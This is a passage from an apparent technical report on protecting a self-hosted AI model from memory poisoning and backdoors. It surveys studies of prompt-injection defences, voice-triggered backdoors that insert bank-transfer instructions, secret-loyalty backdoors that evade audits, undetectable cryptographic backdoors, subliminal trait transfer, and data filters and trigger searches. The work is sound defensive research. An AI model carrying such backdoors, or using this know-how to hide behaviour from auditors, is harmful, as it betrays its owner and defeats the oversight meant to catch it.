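| Defence | What it does | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97 | 71 |
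| MELON | Repeats the work with the user's request hidden | 97 | 67 |
| Watcher | Monitors what the assistant writes to memory | 82 | 67 |
| ClawGuard | Checks actions before they run | 72 | 66 |
| PrivSep | Separates outside text from privileged actions | 60 | 67 |
| ZoneClaw | Keeps outsiders' claims in an untrusted zone | 0 | 114 |

Across all four models, ZoneClaw cut successful attacks from 372 to 6 out of 480, and the assistant completed 458 of the 480 tasks. The researchers had to adapt the other defences to this kind of attack, which may have put those defences at a disadvantage. When the researchers removed ZoneClaw's gatekeeper and copied every claim into the trusted zone, 34 of 60 attacks succeeded.

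Attackers who knew the design also failed in all 30 trials, but the trials covered only one scenario and one model, and a true success rate of nearly 10% could still produce that result. The prototype enforces the zones through each process's instructions and tool permissions rather than through the operating system. It used fewer tokens than the other defences, but handing work from one process to the next made it slower. The owner may also have to confirm some genuine changes, because a client's email about new bank details can look just like an attacker's.

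### Restoring earlier notes

One remedy for a false note that gets through is to ask the assistant to correct its memory. Chen and colleagues tried this in MemSecBench with a general request that did not identify the false note. The assistants removed or neutralised the false note in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but in only 56.1% did they also keep all the good notes they had to keep. Results varied greatly between assistants, even with the same model and memory system. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, OpenClaw repaired 93.3% of cases and Hermes 24.0%.

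Restoring files from a backup does not depend on the model's judgement. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) restored the correct files after all eight attacks they tested, as long as the assistant could not write to the backups' location. When the assistant's account could reach the backups, an attack destroyed them too. Restoring a backup also erases every legitimate note written since it was made, and the owner has to know which backup predates the false note.

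Automatic alarms are little help in finding that date. The same researchers tested nine detectors that watch for changes to an assistant's files. One caught all 55 attacks but also flagged 58 of 60 normal sessions. The two with the fewest false alarms flagged three normal sessions but could assess only 23 of the attacks. Locking the files stopped every kind of tampering they tried, but it also stopped the assistant from saving legitimate notes.

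Deleting the original note may not be enough, because the assistant may have copied its claim into a summary or a client profile. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a repair has to cover these copies too, and should state which ones nobody could check. Restoring an earlier state can also cause new harm. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an assistant may repeat work, such as sending a payment, if the restored memory contains no record of it. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey covers offer any way to roll back.

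## Why a locally adapted model is hard to audit

The owner of the laptop can read her assistant's notes but not its weights. To find out whether the weights contain a backdoor, she or someone she trusts has to audit the model, either by testing what it does or by examining the weight file. Local adaptation makes this audit harder in several ways, some more serious than others.

### The hash no longer matches

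A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, so an owner can compare her file's hash with the developer's to confirm that she has exactly what the developer published. Quantising the model, merging an adapter into it or training it further also changes the hash, and the owner can't tell from the mismatch whether the change was harmless. Many owners never had a file that matched the developer's. Zeng and colleagues point out that the model behind a local agent is often a quantised, fine-tuned or merged copy from a public hub.

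Good record-keeping removes most of this problem. If an owner keeps the base model and the adapter as separate files, she can check each against its published hash, and only the part she trained on her own mail has no published hash to check against. But neither a matching hash nor a signature protects her against a publisher who planted a backdoor, including one that stays dormant until she quantises the model.

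### The training data may be gone

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that an audit is much harder without the training data. The researchers trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only when a user's messages showed a particular kind of extreme view. The models did so in about 70% of such test conversations. The researchers then tried five ways of questioning the models, none of which exposed the behaviour unless the questions drew on the politician's identity. Even then, the highest success rate was 17%. Knowing what activated the behaviour did not help.

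Reading the data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked random samples of 100 training conversations and picked out poisoned ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they made up more. These conversations openly encouraged things like violence and sabotage, which made them easier to spot than a false statement about an invoice would be.

The owner has no access to the data used to train her base model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual position of people who get models from others. The TrojAI programme, funded by a US intelligence research agency, therefore concentrated on examining finished models. In federated learning, secure aggregation hides each device's contribution even from the server. The mail that trained the owner's adapter, however, is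 on her own laptop. If she saves a copy of each week's training set, an auditor can examine it later.

An auditor can sometimes check a model without seeing its fine-tuning data. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method that only requires querying the base and fine-tuned models for their next-token probabilities, but the auditor must start with a list of possible tasks that includes the poisoned one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that comparing the two models' internal activity can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning data, although mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the trace. Fine-tuning on a varied mailbox might have the same effect.

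### There is no second copy

A model trained on one person's mail exists on one laptop. An auditor who examines its weights is usually looking for anomalies, which requires knowing what normal weights look like. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that one earlier detector needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Lelle built a weight-based test that separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on the model used to calibrate it but failed on a larger Qwen model.

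Khilar's own experiments suggest that a much smaller group can be enough. The method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the weights that respond to each token. This score is nearly useless alone, because most of it reflects the base model. Two unrelated clean versions of the same model ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared the suspect model with a handful of clean fine-tuned versions and calculated, for every token,

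z = (s − μ) / σ

where s is the token's score in the suspect model, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in the clean versions. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-ranked candidate was part of the trigger. Five clean versions are enough, and they do not have to share the suspect model's task, so an owner could make them herself from public text.

The evidence comes from models with a few hundred million weights, which Khilar fine-tuned without adapters. An attacker also defeated the measurement by training the backdoor to avoid it, without lowering the attack success rate. Home-made references may therefore help mainly against attackers who do not expect the test.

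### Each update needs a new audit

An assistant that retrains its adapter every week produces 52 models a year. Zeng and colleagues recommend treating weights like program code, with an audit before use and monitoring of every later update. Even if each audit were cheap, the false alarms would add up. With a false-positive rate of 1%, and treating the audits as independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

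1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.41

for a model that was clean all along.

The owner does control when the model is retrained, though, so she can retrain it less often, keep the last version that passed an audit, and limit each new audit to the latest adapter and the mail it was trained on. A customer of an online service usually can't stop the provider from changing the model.

### Computing power and skill

Searching for an input that activates a backdoor was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme's competitions, especially as models grew, but Reese and colleagues warn that this search takes a lot of computing. Examining weights needed less computing and worked best on small models with reference sets. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to set up a dedicated team of testers or use a certification body, but this advice is of little help to an individual working on a laptop.

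Methods that assume less can also require a lot of compute. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes one that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. The auditor fine-tunes a trusted public model to imitate the suspect one on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, which takes about as much compute as a short round of instruction training. The owner could rent a computer or hire an expert, but she would be handing over a model trained on her clients' emails, and such models can leak what they learned.

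Adapters are easier to audit because they are small. The method in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) classifies an adapter from its weights, without using the training data or running the model. The evaluation mostly covers attackers who have not designed their adapters to evade the method.

### Ordinary tests almost never contain the trigger

An owner with no special tools can still give the model ordinary tasks and look for bad answers. Suppose a fraction q of the possible test inputs contain the trigger, and she picks n of them independently at random. Each one misses the trigger with probability 1 − q, so the probability that they all miss it is

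(1 − q)ⁿ

| Share of inputs with the trigger (q) | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

If a fraction q of inputs contain the trigger, an auditor needs about 3/q random tests to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. For a trigger in one input per million, that is three million tests, which would take about 69 days at two seconds each.

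These figures are for the best case, in which the payload always appears when triggered and the owner recognises it. If it appears only half the time, she needs twice as many tests. If the trigger is a nonsense phrase that nobody would type, q is practically zero and no amount of ordinary testing will help. The attacker can still trigger the payload at any time by emailing her the phrase.

Some backdoors are easier to find than the table suggests because they also respond to part of the trigger or to similar phrases, as in the experiments with "James Bond" and with citations of internet standards. Those responses raise the effective value of q, but the auditor still has to guess which subject to try.

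### A voice as the trigger

In *You Are the Trigger* (October 2026), Krčo, Dodd and colleagues built backdoors that respond to one person's ordinary voice. Many voice assistants use one model to turn speech into text and pass the transcript to a language model. Here the attacker tampers with the speech model during fine-tuning. The attack needs no special sound or particular words, and nothing in the transcript shows who was speaking.

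The main target was the actor Judi Dench. The researchers used as little as two minutes of her real speech, plus computer-generated imitations. One backdoored model, Whisper-medium, output a fixed phrase for 90.2% of new recordings of her, compared with 1.7% of recordings of other people. For Parakeet, another speech model, the figures were 97.0% and zero. In Whisper-medium, the attack was less reliable with four other actors, succeeding on 49.9% to 67.7% of their recordings.

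An auditor without the voice that triggers the backdoor would probably miss the payload. Whisper-medium never produced it on three standard collections of test recordings. The backdoor did make Whisper-medium worse at ordinary transcription. On one collection its word error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, which someone comparing it with the original model would notice. Parakeet's error rates rose by less than two percentage points. Two Qwen models that process speech directly would have been much easier to catch because they produced the payload on 26% and 19% of ordinary recordings in one collection.

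The researchers also made the speech models add an instruction to transfer money. Whisper-medium inserted it into 93.2% of the transcripts of Dench's speech. In a simulated bank, four language-model agents given these altered transcripts made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases. (The paper's abstract instead gives 96.9% for insertion and up to 87.5% for transfers.) A subtler version added or removed a word such as "not". It worked on only 35.0% of suitable recordings of the target, but a person skimming the transcript could easily overlook the change.

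If the laptop's owner is the target, she has an advantage over any outside auditor, because she can supply the trigger by talking. For her, q is the backdoor's success rate. The lowest rate among the five actors for the fixed phrase in Whisper-medium was 49.9%. Even at that rate, ten independent recordings would all fail to trigger the backdoor only about once in a thousand tries. She would have to check the transcripts, since the assistant's replies might look normal. The test does not help if the target is a colleague or client whose voice the assistant also hears.

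Local adaptation can even remove this backdoor. Fine-tuning Whisper-medium on clean speech reduced the attack success rate to 2.3% or less for both voices tested. Fine-tuning was less effective on the smaller Qwen model, where one clean dataset reduced the average rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests cannot solve the whole problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

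Their first result applies to any classifier, but only if the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier, which then gives whatever answer the attacker wants when an input has a valid signature. A tester who can't forge a signature will never find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

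A customer of a hosted model has only this kind of access. An owner with the file on her laptop can inspect the model itself, and the construction is not designed to hide the signature checker from her.

The second result is stronger, because the tester has all the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. One of them, the random Fourier features network, classifies an input x by the sign of

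Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer picks the numbers in each gᵢ at random and then learns the weights wᵢ. A dishonest one chooses a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then moves every cosine by half a turn. Since

cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu)

every term changes sign, and so does the answer. The altered gᵢ look random to any efficient test unless somebody can solve a lattice problem of the kind that underlies post-quantum cryptography. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with ordinary numerical software, and their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models.

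*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the theory to some deeper networks. The backdoor it describes lets the trainer find pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Clean networks of this type also contain such pairs, but nobody without the trainer's secret can find them efficiently.

| Result | Models it covers | What the tester has | What undetectability depends on |
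|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs only | Secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | Networks with one hidden layer of cosines and random first-layer weights | All weights and the training data | Hard lattice problems |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of neuron | All weights and the training data | A hard problem about finding sparse patterns in noise |
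| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on how much later layers stretch or shrink differences | All weights | No assumption; even unlimited computing gives little advantage |

None of the results in which the tester has the weights applies to the language model on the laptop. The Fourier backdoor also works by adding a vector to a continuous input, and text has no direct equivalent of that. Bogdanov and colleagues report another weakness in this backdoor, that people without the secret can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the classifier. They also mention a 2024 extension that covers some language models, but it relies on a cryptographic technique that is still far too inefficient for practical use.

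An attacker who can only poison data is more limited than one who can set the model's weights directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose secret rule for recognising a trigger enters the model only through the labels on training examples. The attacker's training procedure turns those examples into a model that recognises triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker cannot use this method to teach the model a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

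Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this argument. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

This proof covers a stranger who poisons the owner's mailbox through labels, but not an uploader who edits weights directly. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which the owner lacks. Kaneko stresses that the result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

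### Defence without detection

A defender may be able to stop a backdoor from working without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested adding different random noise to several copies of an input and averaging the model's answers. This neutralises triggers that change the input by less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change.

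*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses how hard it is for a defender to recognise a trigger when it arrives. With unlimited computing power, this is exactly as hard as learning the function the model computes. Under realistic limits it can be easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough that their workings can be hidden.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to correct some models without looking for a trigger. Its example is a program that adds numbers but gets a random 15% of questions wrong. Suppose the program works modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and the user wants 40 + 25. She picks a random number, say 71, and asks for 40 + 71, which gives 11, and 25 − 71, which gives 54. She then asks for 11 + 54 and gets 65. All three answers are right about 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the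 time, so if she repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, she will almost certainly be correct. Corrupting the answer to 40 + 25 does not help an attacker, because she never asks that question directly.

The same approach can remove backdoors from a model using its inputs and outputs alone, but only if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. The proofs cover answers that are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function that depends mainly on a few simple patterns in the input. Drafting replies to clients has no known structure of this kind, so the laptop's owner cannot rely on this approach.

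## Checking data before training

The laptop's owner can check only the mail that trains her adapter, not the rest of the data behind her assistant's model. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) argues that people usually collect their own fine-tuning data and that such small sets are easier to check.

### Sources and duplicates

The simplest way to check training data is by the source of each example, regardless of its content. TildeOpen's developers did this when they removed the Pravda network's sites from their training data. An assistant's owner could train it only on replies that she typed herself to people she already corresponds with. This would exclude any sentence that a stranger had slipped into one of the assistant's drafts, but it would also exclude the drafts she was happy with.

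Deduplication removes repeated examples. Exact copies have the same hash. To find near copies, a program splits each text into short runs of words and compares the two sets of runs, A and B:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two emails each have 100 distinct runs and share 90 of them, their overlap is 90/110, or 82%, and the deduplication program would keep only one. Fifty copies of a poisoned email would then count as one. But an attacker can have a language model write the same claim in fifty different ways, and deduplication will keep them all.

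### Reading the text

Perplexity filters look for text that a language model rates as improbable, such as a nonsense word in a normal sentence. ONION, a method from 2021, deletes words that make the text around them much less probable. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Llama models with 7 billion weights, using four kinds of trigger in each of four question-answering datasets. The attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time in 11 of the 16 combinations, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 8 to 25 percentage points. ONION did worst when the trigger was a biblical style of writing, which has no odd word to delete. It would have just as much trouble finding a trigger that was a supplier's name.

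A language model can read the data for meaning instead. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples, list any suspicious themes and remove the examples that matched them. It found every poisoned example in a dataset with a nonsense trigger word, but wrongly flagged 6.0% of the clean ones. Counting unusually frequent words worked better on that dataset, with no false alarms. On a subtler dataset about Israeli dishes, the word count found none of the poisoned examples, while a model given a description of how the attack worked found all of them.

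The same reviewer flagged 7.8% of an entirely clean dataset. At that rate, a mailbox of 5,000 emails with 50 poisoned ones would produce about 386 false alarms. Even if the reviewer caught all 50, only about one in nine flagged emails would be poisoned.

### Two methods from 2018

Two methods from 2018, when most research on backdoors concerned image classifiers, examine how a model responds to its training data. In both, the user first trains a model on the suspect data and can discard that model afterwards.

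Activation clustering relies on the different ways a model can reach the same answer. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) explains that clean examples activate neurons that respond to meaningful features, while poisoned ones activate neurons that respond to the trigger. The program runs all the examples with one label through the model and records the neuron activations in the last hidden layer. It compresses each record to a few numbers and divides the examples into two clusters. Poisoned examples should end up together, usually in the smaller cluster. However, the program makes two clusters even if all the data is clean. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a study of medical images, adds a safeguard against this but still expects some false alarms.

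The other method gives each example a score. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, defined it as

sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

where rᵢ is the list of numbers with which the model represents example i, and r̄ is the average over all examples with the same label. Subtracting the average centres the representations. The vector v is their top singular direction, the one along which they vary most.

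Suppose a model represents each email with only two numbers, and email E is poisoned.

| Email | Representation | After subtracting the average (2, 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| C | (1, 0) | (−1, −2) | 1 |
| D | (1, 4) | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| E | (6, 2) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The squares in the first centred column add up to 20, those in the second add up to 10, and the two columns are uncorrelated. The top direction is therefore v = (1, 0), and E gets by far the highest score.

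The method fails if the clean emails differ from each other more than the poisoned ones differ from them. If the second numbers of A to D were −1, 5, −2 and 6, the average would stay the same, but the squares in the second column would add up to 50, so v would become (0, 1). The clean emails would then score 9, 9, 16 and 16, and the poisoned one would score zero.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if

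|μ_clean − μ_poisoned|² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the μs are the groups' average representations, σ² is a limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. If 5% of the data is poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At 1% they must be about 24σ apart. The method may work at smaller distances too, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Rare poison is harder to find because it has less effect on the direction v.

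In the experiments, 250 poisoned images among about 5,000 with the same label were enough to create a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. Tran and colleagues removed the images with the highest scores and trained the model again. They removed 1.5 times the maximum number of images they thought could be poisoned. Retraining without these images usually brought the error rate on triggered images to within one percentage point of a clean model's. The user has to guess the maximum number of poisoned images, and the method failed when applied directly to the pixels.

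### Results on language models

Replies to clients have no labels, so a filter has to compare all kinds of replies at once. Zhao and colleagues tested two clustering methods adapted to language models. CUBE clusters internal representations, as activation clustering does, and GraCeFul clusters gradients, the changes each example would make to the weights.

Their own method, GradSentry, scores each example separately. It takes the gradient for the model's output layer, finds its 16 largest singular values, and divides each by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆. The score is

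H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

The score is near 0 if the example pushes the weights mainly in one direction and 1 if it pushes them equally in all 16. The researchers expected poisoned examples to score higher because these examples have to teach both the normal task and the response to the trigger.

The datasets had 3,401 to 5,000 examples, about the size of one person's mailbox, and 10% of the examples were poisoned. The third column is calculated from the researchers' published scores.

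| Filter | Poisoned examples found | Removed examples that were really poisoned | Examples kept when all were clean (average) | Time on a data-centre processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98–100% | 19–55% | 73% | 4–16 minutes |
| GraCeFul | 89–100% | about 100% | 79% | 3–10 minutes |
| GradSentry | 100% | 54% to nearly 100% | 97% | 2–3 minutes |

GraCeFul removed almost no clean examples from poisoned datasets, but it discarded nearly half of one dataset that contained no poison. This again shows the weakness of clustering, which divides the clean data when there is no poisoned group to separate.

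GraCeFul missed about 39 of the 340 poisoned examples in one dataset, but the attack success rate there still fell to zero. A filter can therefore be useful without catching every poisoned example, if too few remain to establish the backdoor.

These good results come from poison that was easy to detect. Every poisoned answer included the same invitation to click a link, unrelated to the question. A short, plausible answer such as "already approved" might leave a weaker trace in the gradient. GradSentry still found all the poison when the researchers tried to disguise it.

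### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Sometimes the owner learns about a problem only after training, for example when the assistant describes an unapproved invoice as approved. The owner can then use attribution methods to look for the training examples that caused the answer.

The direct way to measure one example's influence is to train again without it and see what changes. For 5,000 emails, at an hour per training run, this would take 208 days. Influence functions estimate the effect from a single trained model. If B measures how strongly the model favours the bad answer, and ℓ(z) is the loss on example z, the estimated influence of z is

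I(z) ≈ −∇B · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient for example z, ∇B is the gradient for the bad answer, and H describes how the total loss curves around the trained weights. The score is high if learning z also makes the bad answer more likely. H has a row and a column for every weight, so even for the small adapter of 65,536 weights described earlier, it would have 4.3 billion entries. Practical methods approximate H or leave it out.

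The approximations can fail badly on backdoors. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. They then ranked the examples by their estimated influence on the bad answers that the trigger produced. Of the ten examples that classical influence functions ranked highest, between 0.7% and 5.3% were poisoned on average, no better than picking at random. LESS, a related method that needs less compute, reached 24% at best, compared with more than 90% when the task was to find openly harmful examples.

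For each example, the researchers' own method combines the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with the gradient at the start of the answer, then looks for training examples that resemble a bad answer. All of the top ten matches were poisoned, as were at least 99.7% of the top 250. But the method only works for someone who has already seen the backdoor produce a bad answer.

This is difficult partly because "influence" has several meanings. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of one extra training step on an example with the effect of giving the example slightly more weight and letting training settle again. On a small image classifier, the two rankings were almost unrelated, and approximation error was not the cause. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked influence estimates by retraining small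 language models on controlled data. The highest-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property in question. A high score is therefore a reason to read an email, but not proof that the email did the damage.

Other methods avoid gradients. *Daunce* (2025) reports tracing triggered answers from two OpenAI models back to backdoored examples without access to the models' weights. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to trace malicious code back to the fine-tuning examples responsible. Influence scores can also help before anyone sees a bad answer. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses them to shortlist suspicious summaries, which a second filter then checks for meaning.

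### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these filters depend on poisoned examples differing from clean ones in some way a program can detect. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case they called subliminal learning, in which the wording shows almost no such difference.

Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers, then trained an adapter for a second copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never saw the instruction about the animal. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal, up from 8.9% before training.

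Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an unstable way to pass on a trait. It weakened when the adapter's rank was too high or too low, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the standard instruction at the start of each conversation differed between training and testing. This instability is less reassuring for the laptop's owner, who trains adapters and probably uses the same instruction every day.

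Teacher and student normally have to share a base model for a trait to pass between them. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the original study a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. For example, Qwen chose dogs 10.1% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo model that preferred dogs, and 5.2% of the time afterward.

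Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, cite a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that explains why a shared base matters. In a simplified version, the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by δ. Its outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J records how each output responds to each weight. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and δ is

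δ · ηJᵀJδ = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, and normally moves towards it, whatever the outputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently and the argument no longer holds.

Backdoors can also pass through number sequences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student model trained on 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. That student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which an ordinary dataset doesn't include. A second version of the experiment used only the numbers and involved 4.5 million sequences.

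According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the trait's transfer depends on a few tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions, and hiding these tokens during training mostly stops it. Egan and colleagues note that such defences require knowing the trait in advance. They instead look for what the weight changes from several datasets by one teacher have in common. This method identified animal preferences without the trait being specified in advance, but the owner would rarely have several datasets from the same source.

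### Phantom transfer

Draganov and colleagues extended the idea to ordinary questions and answers and to models that do not share a base model. Their teacher had a hidden preference for one of four subjects, and they removed every answer that visibly expressed it. GPT-4.1 and OLMo 2 still picked up the preference when trained on answers written by Gemma 3. The strength of the effect varied widely in further tests on other models. When the preference was for Ronald Reagan, the student named him as its favourite 96% of the time with Qwen3-14B but only 6% with Gemma 4. The researchers suggest that different models learn similar associations between subjects and subtle choices of wording.

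Eleven defences were tested on the data. The word count and the language-model reviewer each flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. Telling the reviewer the target and the method hardly helped. Having another model reword every answer helped more, but did not stop the attack. The attack's success was measured by how often GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after training. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

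| Target | Random 10% of examples removed | Filtered by a reviewer that knew the attack | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Activation clustering and spectral signatures also failed, with rates of 30% to 78% on GPT-4.1 Mini. The test was unfair to both methods because the researchers applied them to representations from a general-purpose text model instead of the model being trained. The datasets were also 100% poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from.

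In a separate experiment, the strength of the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, unlike the backdoors that needed only 250 documents. At a 40% share, a set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. An ordinary correspondent could not supply that much of the owner's training data, though the publisher of a ready-made dataset can supply all of it.

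### A few thousand emails

For a set this small, rules about sources probably offer the most protection for the least work. Besides training only on replies she wrote, the owner can limit how many examples come from any one correspondent. With a limit of ten, an attacker who needs 50 poisoned pairs has to get them in through five correspondents. She should be more careful with model-written examples from a public hub, because a filter may not detect poisoning in them.

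She could also read every reply herself. At ten seconds each, 5,000 replies would take about 14 hours, but a weekly batch of 100 would take 17 minutes. A language model running on the laptop could read them first without sending her clients' mail anywhere. GradSentry took two or three minutes on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a laptop would need much longer, if it could run the method at all.

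False alarms do less harm here than when she audits a whole model, because she can leave out the suspicious emails. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, CUBE discarded about a third of the clean examples, but accuracy fell by only two percentage points. An auditor would want her to save each week's training set. If she does, she should also save any bad answer the assistant gives later, because the best tracing methods need both.

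## Searching a model for its hidden trigger

The laptop's owner or an auditor who never sees a base model's training data has to check the finished model file. Random testing almost never hits a rare trigger, so researchers have written programs that use the model's probabilities to guide the search.

### Trigger inversion

The oldest of these methods, trigger inversion, starts from a possible payload and looks for a short addition that produces it on many unrelated inputs. If a is the payload, b is a candidate trigger and each x is an ordinary input, the program looks for the b that minimises

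L(b) = −Σ log p(a | x + b)

where p is the probability that the model responds with a. Ordinary inputs have different correct answers, so a small addition that forces the same answer on all of them suggests a backdoor.

Searching for a trigger works well on image classifiers because they have few possible labels, so an auditor can try each in turn. Pixels can also be adjusted gradually. A program can make one pixel slightly brighter, check whether the loss falls, and keep adjusting it in whichever direction lowers the loss. For the street-sign classifier in *BadNets*, this search might find a small yellow square.

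A search for a text trigger can't move in small steps, because no token lies halfway between two others. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000³, or about 33 trillion, possible three-token triggers. Testing a thousand of them every second would take roughly 1,000 years. The payload is usually unknown too, and a seven-token payload could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3 × 10³¹ (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *BAIT*).

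Some words also produce the suspected payload without a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model that rates reviews towards "positive". A search for the invoice backdoor would similarly turn up phrases like "signed off by the client". The program has to exclude such words and phrases, or it will report backdoors in models that have none.

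Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the payload together. They planted a backdoor in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights and ran four existing search programs for 1,000 steps each. The true trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1, but all four programs ended at around 4.5. The loss rose and fell as each new payload token made the earlier ones harder to keep.

In a larger test, five programs of this kind had an average AUC of 0.61. The AUC is the probability that a program scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

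### Finding the payload instead

BAIT, Shen and colleagues' scanner, searches for the payload rather than the trigger. Poisoned training teaches a model to write the payload after the trigger, but also to continue the payload from its earlier words. An auditor who supplies the first word may therefore get the rest without knowing the trigger.

Suppose a share ε of the training answers are the payload, and a share q of the clean answers happen to start with the same token. Among all the answers that start with this token, the payload's share is

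s = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)q)

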